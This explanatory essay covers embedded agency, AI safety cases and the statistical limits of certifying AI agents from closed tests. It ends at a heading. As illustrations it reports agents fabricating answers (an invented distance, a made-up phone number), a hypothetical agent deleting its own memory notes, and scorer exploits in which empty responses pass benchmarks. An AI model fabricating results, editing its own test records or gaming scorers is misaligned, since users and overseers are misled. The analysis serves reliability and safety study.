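# Embedded agency and open environments: why AI systems that share their world with other agents are hard to certify

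## What is an embedded agent, and what is a certificate?

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any computer program that acts in the world, since the machine running it is part of that world. The term distinguishes these agents from the idealised agent described in much of the mathematics of rational action, which is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Researchers call that idealised agent dualistic, or Cartesian, by analogy with the view that mind and matter are separate substances.

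The difference between dualistic and embedded agents matters to anyone who has to vouch for an AI system before it is used. A laboratory can report that a system behaved well on a test, but buyers and regulators want a stronger claim, called a certificate. A certificate is a justified claim that a named system will keep a stated property under stated conditions, with stated confidence. Getting from test results to a certificate takes fairly little further argument for a dualistic agent and much more for an embedded one.

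### The agent and its environment

The standard picture comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook sets it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. The environment returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, together with a new state, $S_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. (Many authors bundle what the agent observes with its reward and call the bundle a percept.) A single function describes how the environment behaves:

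$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's part in the loop is its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action.

In the chapter, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside the robot's body. So does the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The formalism assumes this condition but does not guarantee that a particular machine meets it.

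The line between agent and environment can also be drawn in different places. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, torque on the tyres, or the choice of where to go, and the chapter leaves the reader to decide whether any of these is the right level. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and that the choice can change quantities as central as the optimal policy. In one of their examples, a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. An engineer modelling a task is free to choose among such boundaries, but someone who signs a certificate has to specify which one it applies to.

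### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the two kinds of agent with two cartoon characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but once he does, he knows what any sequence of button presses will produce. He never needs to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same comparison for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent.

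Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she cannot treat it as a function that she feeds inputs into. The action she is going to take is itself a fact about that environment. This makes it hard to say even what "choose" means, since Emmy will take only one action and it is unclear what it means to compare it with actions that never happen.

Demski and Garrabrant list four features that agents like Emmy share:

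- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment. Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and strikes out those that conflict with what the agent observes. Emmy cannot store even one of those worlds in full detail.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. Emmy therefore needs some assurance that a change will help, and that it will leave her original goals intact.
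- They consist of parts similar to those of the environment. Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy can break, and a part of her that pursues some subgoal may come to work against the rest.

"Embedded Agency" derives four research problems from these features: what it means to optimise from inside the world, how to model a world larger than the model, how to hand goals to a more capable successor, and how to keep an agent's subsystems from working against it. The paper cautions that neither the features nor the problems divide cleanly into separate categories.

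### One agent on one server

A hypothetical case shows how closely connected the features are. A company sets an AI agent to manage its web server. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it prompts, stores its notes and carries out its commands. The scaffold runs on the same server, and the agent has permission to edit any file there. When the disk fills up one night, the agent deletes a large folder of old text files. The folder held the agent's notes from earlier sessions, including a warning never to restart the database during business hours. The next day the scaffold has no notes to give the model, and the agent restarts the database at noon.

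The deletion was an output, because the agent sent the command to the server. It also changed the agent's later inputs and, because the agent's actions had depended on the notes, its policy. If we draw the agent's boundary around the model alone, the notes belong to the environment, but that boundary leaves out part of the company's agent. If the boundary also includes the notes, then the agent used an ordinary output channel to change part of itself.

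The channels fail in this way because part of the agent, its memory, is a set of files, and a delete command treats them like any other files. An agent with a complete model of the server would have known what the folder was for, but the server holds far more than the language model can take in at once, and a complete model would have to include the agent too. The agent could add a rule to its own instructions to protect the folder, but that is self-modification, and the agent can get it wrong for the same reason it got the deletion wrong.

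Suppose the company now starts a second copy of the agent on the same machine. Both copies write to the same notes, and each reads the other's entries as if they were its own memories. Demski and Garrabrant describe this kind of link when they write that an environment sufficiently larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which destroy any clean channels there were.

If the company rents its model from a provider, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are stored on the provider's machines, and the agent cannot edit them from the server. This protection is only partial, because the policy also depends on the instructions and the notes.

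### Where the idea came from

Two AI theorists, Orseau and Ring, gave the first formal treatment of embedded agents in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They worried that an agent might take large risks if it didn't know that something outside it could alter its memory or computing device. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), a companion paper, covers the case where the environment can rewrite the agent's memory, and shows that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

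The main paper removes the wall between agent and environment in two steps. In the first, the agent's code and memory move into the environment. At each time step the agent proposes a next version of itself, and the environment determines which version in fact runs. A separate, unlimited machine still does the agent's thinking. The second step takes that machine away, so that the environment itself computes the agent. What remains is this:

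$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent at time $t$, represented as a string of bits, and $\rho$ is the probability that the universe produces that string given everything that came before. The function $u$ scores the history so far, $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$, and $V$ is the expected sum of the weighted future scores. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those within some length limit. Actions and observations no longer appear in the formula. The programmers choose $\pi_1$, and $\rho$ determines how likely each later version of the agent is. Orseau and Ring note that once the program is running, the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

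Critics have found this too general to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes and so includes no way to compute $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring had themselves conceded that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$.

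Orseau answered the general complaint in an interview, which Muehlhauser (2013) published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that if the framework is hard to work with, the difficulty comes from the real world. He also said that the dualistic picture is quite safe as long as one can treat the agent's skull and brain as unbreakable, unageing and unaffected by drugs, heat or magnetic fields. Software rarely meets that standard, and Orseau observed that source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain.

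Work on the topic then moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. In a 2015 technical report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares asked how an agent could infer, from its sensory data, a universe that contains and computes it. Demski and Garrabrant's illustrated series followed in 2018, opening with the essay *Embedded Agents*, where Alexei and Emmy first appear. According to MIRI's page on *Embedded Agency*, an article version came out in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all versions in August 2020. The vocabulary has since spread. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, contrast "decoupled" agents with embedded ones that predict their own actions along with everything else.

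### The four parts of a certificate

The model for a certificate is the safety case, a document that engineers in dangerous industries write to argue that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case requires an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A certificate has four parts: a system, a property, conditions and confidence. The Ministry's definition includes the first three, with safety as the property.

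In the dualistic picture the first three parts are easy to write down. Fix a policy $\pi$ and an environment $p$, and the probability of any history from a given starting state follows:

$$\Pr(\text{history}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The system is $\pi$ and the conditions are $p$. The property is a set of acceptable histories, and the certificate states that their total probability is high enough. The certificate depends on $\pi$ and $p$ not changing. Each part needs more care for the agent on the server.

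The *system* a certificate covers has to be a particular model with particular instructions, notes, tools and permissions. When the notes vanished, the certified system arguably ceased to exist, though the company went on using an agent with the same name.

The *property* being certified must be specific enough to check, such as "deletes customer data without approval in fewer than one task in ten thousand" rather than "safe."

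A certificate has to state the conditions under which it applies, because no agent does well in every environment. Orseau and Ring observe that when the environment contains the agent's code, one can construct, for any agent, an environment that always gives that agent zero reward and every other agent full reward. For the server, the conditions might be a particular machine, a given range of traffic, and no second agent with permission to write to the disk.

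*Confidence* is how far the evidence supports the failure rate stated in the property. It is easy to confuse with the failure rate itself, here one in ten thousand, which is how often the agent errs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expresses confidence in a safety case's main claim, in its example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", as a number between 0 and 1. Zero means no confidence that the argument adequately supports the claim, and one means complete confidence.

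The claim also has to be justified, and test results are only part of a justification. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue that a system is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is one piece of evidence among many.

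### Closed tests and open environments

A closed test is an evaluation with fixed tasks, a fixed scorer and an environment meant to be cut off from the rest of the world. At the other end of the scale, an open environment is a setting where nobody has fixed the situations or participants in advance, and where the participants may react to the system.

| Setting | What stays fixed | What the agent can change | Who can react |
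|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering benchmark | Questions, answer key, scoring rule | Only its own answer | Nobody |
| Sandboxed coding task | Starting files, the tests that grade the work | Files and processes inside the sandbox | Nobody, provided the sandbox holds |
| Live purchasing agent | Little besides the buyer's instructions and budget | Money, orders, stock, its own record as a customer | Sellers, payment firms, other buyers and their agents |

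*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gradient, from single questions to long tasks in real settings. That gradient also reflects how long a task takes and how closely people read the logs, so a project in which agents wrote a C compiler inside a sandbox falls at its open end. Judged on openness alone, the project belongs beside the coding task.

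The same language model could appear in all three rows, and it is part of the physical world in each, but the dualistic picture does more harm in some rows than in others. A model that answers one question and then starts afresh on the next is close to Alexei, because it takes in text and puts out text, and its output never affects its later input. In the coding task, the agent's edits do affect its later input, since it has to work with the files it has already changed. But the evaluator can restore the sandbox and run the task again.

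Nobody can reset a market to an earlier state. A seller who notices that a purchasing agent always takes the first listing under a certain price can rewrite the listing the same afternoon. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran an experiment near this end of the scale when they had Claude manage a small office shop with real customers, inventory and money. Kapoor and colleagues ran another in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it through Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable manual intervention after it lost track of where certain credentials were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A test of coding skill alone would not have revealed this, because it involves no review form and no reviewer.

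This realism reduces the evaluator's control. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such runs are hard to reproduce and do not provide a clean ranking of models. When a task involves the internet, the information available to the agent also grows over time, so an evaluation repeated a year later is not comparable with the first.

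## What does passing a closed test show?

A closed test trades realism for control, so the evaluator can run thousands of trials under the same conditions and count the failures. If certain assumptions hold, that count supports a precise statement about how often the system fails. The best possible result is that the system passes every trial.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the system fails each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. To get a bound, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

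$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any failure rate above this bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty, so the evaluator rules those rates out with 95% confidence.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. If people use the product 10,000 times a day, a failure rate at that bound could still mean about ten failures a day. The server agent's hypothetical certificate, for fewer than one unapproved deletion in 10,000 tasks, would require about 30,000 clean runs.

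Refuting such a claim takes far fewer runs than confirming it. If the true rate were one in ten thousand, an evaluator would see two or more failures in 3,000 runs less than 4% of the time. Two unapproved deletions in a test of that size would therefore be strong evidence against the certificate.

It is easy to misread the 95%. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an observer should believe who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

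$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after $t_0$ clean hours, the odds of another $t_0$ clean hours are even. If we count uses instead of hours, 3,000 clean runs give even odds that the next 3,000 uses will also be clean. At 10,000 uses a day, those 3,000 uses take about seven hours. The chance of a clean first day is 3,000/13,000, or 23%.

### Situations the test left out

So far the calculation treats deployment as more of the same. Suppose instead that 1% of the situations in deployment are of kinds that the test never sampled. Write $u$ for that share and $q$ for the failure rate within it. Then

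$$\text{failure rate} \;\le\; (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u\,q$$

The test runs contain no information about $q$, so in the worst case $q = 1$.

| Clean runs | Bound if the test covers everything | Worst case if it misses 1% | Worst-case failures a day at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.98% | 198 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 110 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 100 |

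Going from 3,000 runs to 300,000 lowers the worst case by a tenth of a percentage point. A hundred runs drawn from the missing 1% would do more. If they all came out clean, $q$ would be below about 3%, and the overall bound would drop to roughly 0.13%. (Adding two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence only guarantees 90% for the sum.)

The gap arises because people write tests from the situations they have thought of and can stage and score. An open environment keeps producing others, so the evaluator usually doesn't know $u$ either. Bad luck in sampling does not explain a gap this large, because 3,000 situations drawn at random from real use would almost certainly include at least one from a group that makes up 1% of that use.

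The 3,000 clean runs are not evidence of how well the system generalises to the remaining 1% of situations, so a value of $q$ below 1 needs other support. Still, $q = 1$ may be far too pessimistic for a system that handles the other 99%. If the system failed at a tenth of the remaining situations, the bound would be about 0.2%, only double the original figure, and for many systems that may be a fair guess.

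### Failures too rare to count

Even when a test covers everything, the 3/n bound is of little use if the tolerable failure rate is tiny. Flight computers, for example, may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for this directly. A system that just meets the requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and they note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten.

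They also considered a shortcut: fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

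The alternative is to have very strong reasons for confidence before the test begins. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. A good track record adds less confidence than one might expect. If a developer's last $n$ products all met their target, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected probability that the next one will too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic.

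Engineers still recommend statistical tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Driverless cars present the same problem on public roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark for human drivers. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimates that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover the distance required. She estimates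 that 10,000 cars would need six weeks, but a developer with that many cars on the road has already deployed them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimate that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence.

An evaluator can run many copies of software quickly and cheaply, which is an advantage over testing cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then set the limit, such as whether to trust the test harness or the oracle that decides which outputs are correct. They also say that the ceiling on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect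 about it, and that people often misread their 1993 paper as setting a fixed number. A short task for a language-model agent costs little to repeat, so the number of runs is seldom the main difficulty for claims of around one failure in a thousand.

### Five assumptions

The step from "no failures in $n$ trials" to "a failure rate below $3/n$ in deployment" depends on five assumptions:

1. Deployment presents the same mix of situations as the test.
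2. The trials are independent of one another.
3. The system does not change.
4. The environment does not react to the system.
5. The system cannot affect the scorer.

In the dualistic picture, the last three hold automatically, because the policy is a fixed function, the environment's rules are fixed, and the agent can't alter how its reward is calculated. All three can fail for an embedded agent. A new note in its memory makes it a different system from the one that passed the test. A seller who studies a purchasing agent can steer it towards situations it handles badly. An agent that can edit its own test results can produce a record with no failures, however often it actually fails.

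The first two assumptions can fail even for an agent sealed off from its environment. Independence often fails because of how evaluators build a test. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and an agent that passes a task once will pass it every time. The evaluator then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini set out the first assumption in 1993, that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. A reliability figure describes a product in one environment. They observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate one figure from the other. A mechanical engineer can often get around this problem by overloading a part, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Software failures tend to come from specific,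 non-obvious combinations of events, so software that passes a harder test can still fail an easier one that contains an untried combination.

### A tool-using agent outside its training conditions

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the first assumption in a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 software tools. One tool takes a phone number and returns the name of a place, and another takes a name and returns map coordinates. To locate a place from its phone number, the agent has to use the first tool and then the second. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with random strings so the model could not answer from memory, and they kept the training and test databases separate.

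Lv and colleagues trained one version of the agent by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on getting the right answer. Both did well on a closed test of 880 questions. The researchers then changed the requests, the tools or the tools' replies. When they changed how the tools worked, they updated the documentation that the agent could read.

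| Change at test time | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None (the closed test) | about 82% | about 91% |
| One field renamed in the tool-call format | 82% | 92% |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 75% | 61% |
| Same task structure moved to medical registration | 59% | 88% |
| Order of the tools reversed | 40% | 44% |

For the last row, they replaced the tool that turns a phone number into a name with one that turns a name into a phone number, and reversed the other links in the chain in the same way. Both agents often acted as if the old order still held. The reinforcement-trained agent's margin of error on the closed test is about two percentage points either way, but its accuracy fell by 48 points when the order changed. The margin of error reflects only chance variation in which questions of the same kind were sampled, so it doesn't measure how much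 accuracy could change on a different kind of question.

Which agent holds up better depends on the change. Lv and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning generalises better, and the medical tasks support this: the agent trained that way kept 96% of its accuracy. But it lost 30 points when the request was surrounded by irrelevant text, while the imitation-trained agent lost seven. The two agents' closed-test scores would not have predicted either result.

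Improvement on the closed test was also a poor predictor of improvement elsewhere. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, the reinforcement-trained agent's score rose from about 54% to 91% on the closed test, but only from 37% to 44% with the tools reversed.

In another condition, Lv and colleagues disabled a tool that the agent needed and offered no substitute, so the right response was to decline. The original model declined 12.2% of the time, but after 800 steps of imitation training it declined 0.2% of the time. In one transcript, the imitation-trained agent learned that the distance calculator was unavailable and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres anyway. The reinforcement-trained agent acknowledged the same tool error in one run and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that this second agent had learned to answer no matter what, because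 its training rewards were based on the assumption that every problem had a solution. For the imitation-trained agent, the failure rate $q$ in this unsampled kind of situation was 99.8%, so the worst case in the earlier calculation is plausible.

Lv and colleagues fixed this by adding the missing examples of unrecoverable errors to the imitation training, after which the agent declined in about 99% of such cases. Adding only examples of other unexpected feedback, such as a notice to use a different tool, left the rate of declining at 1.7%.

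The best current systems cannot be assumed to show drops this large. The model is small and old by the standards of 2026, the tasks are simple, and Lv and colleagues chose the changes to find weaknesses. A frontier model may well read the documentation more carefully. The experiment also gives values of $q$ for certain changes, but not $u$, which is how often those changes happen in practice. The results do have some support from outside the sandbox, because Lv and colleagues saw the same patterns of failure when they replaced the distance calculator with a commercial mapping service and retrained both agents.

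### Faulty benchmarks and different scaffolds

The results of a closed test can also be wrong for the tasks it includes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents against two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the scorer should award a pass only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed the first requirement, and seven failed the second.

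One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, includes impossible requests in its airline tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is no change, so an agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any. The tests in KernelBench, which covers code for graphics processors, were so incomplete that they overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points. Other faults lower scores, as in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites and the sites' own rate limits stopped them from finishing.

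Faults in the scorer weaken the 3/n bound even when every trial is independent and representative. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, then 3,000 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it never detects some kind of failure, the runs give no bound on that kind.

A score also measures a model together with its scaffold. Suppose the organisers of a puzzle benchmark run the same model twice. It solves 60% of the puzzles with the standard scaffold they use for every developer's models, and 95% with one that its own developer built to manage what stays in the model's context.

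The first score is the right one for comparing models, because they all run on the same scaffold. The second shows what the model can do with software that suits it. A company that builds its own scaffold will have a third system, and neither score establishes how that system will perform. Its score may not even fall between the two, since the company's scaffold could be worse than the standard one.

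### What fixed tests are good for

A fixed benchmark is good for comparing systems. If two systems attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold and scorer, neither can score higher because its questions were easier. The ranking may not carry over to other tasks, but anyone with access to the benchmark and the systems can check it. For that reason, Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to freeze the environment on release and to avoid live websites. This is sound advice for measurement, but it also means that the test covers less of real use each year, because the world keeps changing.

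Closed tests are also useful for catching regressions. A developer who changes a model, an instruction or a tool can rerun earlier tests to see what has stopped working. The tests do not have to represent deployment for this purpose, because a system that can no longer do something it used to do reliably has lost an ability, however often real use depends on it.

Fixed conditions also let an evaluator find causes. Lv and colleagues worked in a sandbox because live services are unstable and hard to control, and faults in those services would have made the results harder to interpret. They could attribute the 48-point drop to the reversed tools because they had a stable closed-test score for comparison.

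## Can an agent model a world that contains it?

A closed test leaves out some of the situations that the agent will meet in deployment, and a developer may hope that the agent will learn to handle them as they arise. Learning theory offers strong guarantees that support this hope, but many of them assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. An embedded agent has trouble meeting this assumption because the true environment contains the agent itself.

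### Why the model is never complete

Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model alone would be as big as the agent.

Counting states gives the same result. Suppose the agent's memory holds $n$ bits, so it has $2^n$ possible states. A world consisting of this memory and a single light switch has $2^{n+1}$ states. Even if the agent used its whole memory to record the state of the world, each memory state would have to stand for two world states on average.

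The agent could save space by storing the laws of physics and a starting state, from which everything else follows. It would then have to work out the consequences, which it could do only approximately. Standard Bayesian theory does not describe such an agent, because it assumes that a learner knows every consequence of its hypotheses.

Some obstacles would remain even if the agent had more memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then deliberately build something different. No map of that road can be accurate, however detailed. A purchasing agent has a milder version of this problem if sellers can read its price forecasts and adjust their prices.

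People and programs get by with incomplete models all the time. An agent with an incomplete model loses the guarantees that depend on a complete one.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a prior probability $\pi(h)$. When evidence $e$ comes in, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{h(e)\,\pi(h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(e)$$

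Here $h(e)$ is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis $h$, and $P(e)$ is the learner's own probability for it, averaged over all the hypotheses. No term in that average is negative, so $P(e)$ is at least as large as any single term $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{1}{P(e)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{h(e)} + \log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The quantity on the left is the learner's log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. Giving probability 1/2 to what happened adds one bit of loss, and giving it 1/4 adds two. The inequality therefore limits how far the learner's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis it considers. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000, the limit is $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. This limit applies to the whole run, so over a million forecasts the average excess is at most 0.00001 bits.

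The derivation doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the probabilities as the learner's trust in them. The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best expert, so the guarantee is weak if that expert is poor.

### AIXI and its hypotheses

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, takes every computer program as a hypothesis. At step $k$ it picks the action

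$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a program for $U$, a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Each $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. The last sum includes every program that turns the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ into exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$.
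- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $\ell(q)$ bits long. It equals the chance that a run of coin flips would spell out that program, so each extra bit halves the weight. Theorists call this weighting the Solomonoff prior.
- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the last step, $m$.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action for that point in the future.

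The bounded-loss property also holds for AIXI. A ten-bit program has a prior of 1/1,024, so the total loss of AIXI's forecasts can exceed that program's by at most about 10 bits. A one-megabyte program is eight million bits long, so the limit is about eight million bits, which allows a very long run of bad forecasts.

AIXI's forecasts will rival those of any computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but its actions have no such guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant describe two optimality results, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, which is nearly true by definition. The second is for a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. This agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. It is optimal in the long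 run in any environment that a program with access to coin flips could produce.

Choosing good actions is harder than making good forecasts because an agent can test only its forecasts about the actions it takes. Suppose the server agent wrongly believes that a backup command wipes the disk. It never runs the command, so its record of forecasts stays perfect and the error goes uncorrected. Random exploration would expose this mistake, but if every hypothesis the agent considers is wrong, the agent just shifts its trust to another wrong one.

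AIXI itself would violate the assumption if someone could put it in the world. Its hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A small example shows what happens when realizability fails. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses: the chance of heads is 0.4, or it is 0.6. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so after $H$ heads and $T$ tails the odds are

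$$1.5^{\,H-T}$$

The lead $H - T$ is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero but also wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner's beliefs swing for ever. Even so, the learner is confident most of the time. A lead of 12 is enough to make it 99% sure, and after 10,000 flips the chance that one side leads by at least 12 is about 91%. Whenever the learner is that sure, it is sure of something false, and it will later be just as sure of the opposite.

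The bounded-loss property holds throughout, so the learner's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But each hypothesis loses an average of 0.03 bits per flip more than a forecaster who knows the coin is fair, or almost 300 bits over 10,000 flips.

Suppose the learner can bet a dollar at even money on either side of each flip, for a fee of ten cents. When it is sure that heads has a 0.6 chance, it expects to win 20 cents before the fee and 10 cents after it. In fact, it loses an average of ten cents per bet. Over 10,000 flips, it bets about 96% of the time and loses about $960, while expecting to win nearly as much.

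*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses the same case with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. For a coin, letting the learner consider every bias in between solves the problem. But in the paper's main experiments, which use regression (fitting a curve to data), a continuous range of hypotheses did not help. Standard Bayesian forecasts had a good log loss, but until about the hundredth data point their squared error was roughly three times that of the best available hypothesis. The paper itself calls the data "evilly chosen". Still, the result shows that a bound on one kind of loss may be of little use to someone who cares about another.

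The learner swings endlessly only if the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. When one is closer, the learner settles on it. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a signal appears two-thirds of the time, and the learner considers only frequencies of 4/5 and 1/2. By the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, 4/5 is slightly closer (0.021 against 0.025), so the learner becomes certain of 4/5 and keeps that false belief.

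When an agent's actions affect its evidence, its beliefs can again swing back and forth, even without a tie between hypotheses. Suppose a navigation program considers two hypotheses, that the north road is always quicker and that the south road is. Actually, whichever road it recommends fills up with cars. When the program favors the north road, it sends traffic north, and the resulting jam is evidence for the south road. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives the general rule that beliefs roughly concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the data, given how often the agent has taken each action so far. When the actions change, so does the best-fitting hypothesis. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) likewise identifies this feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence as the reason beliefs fail to converge.

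### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

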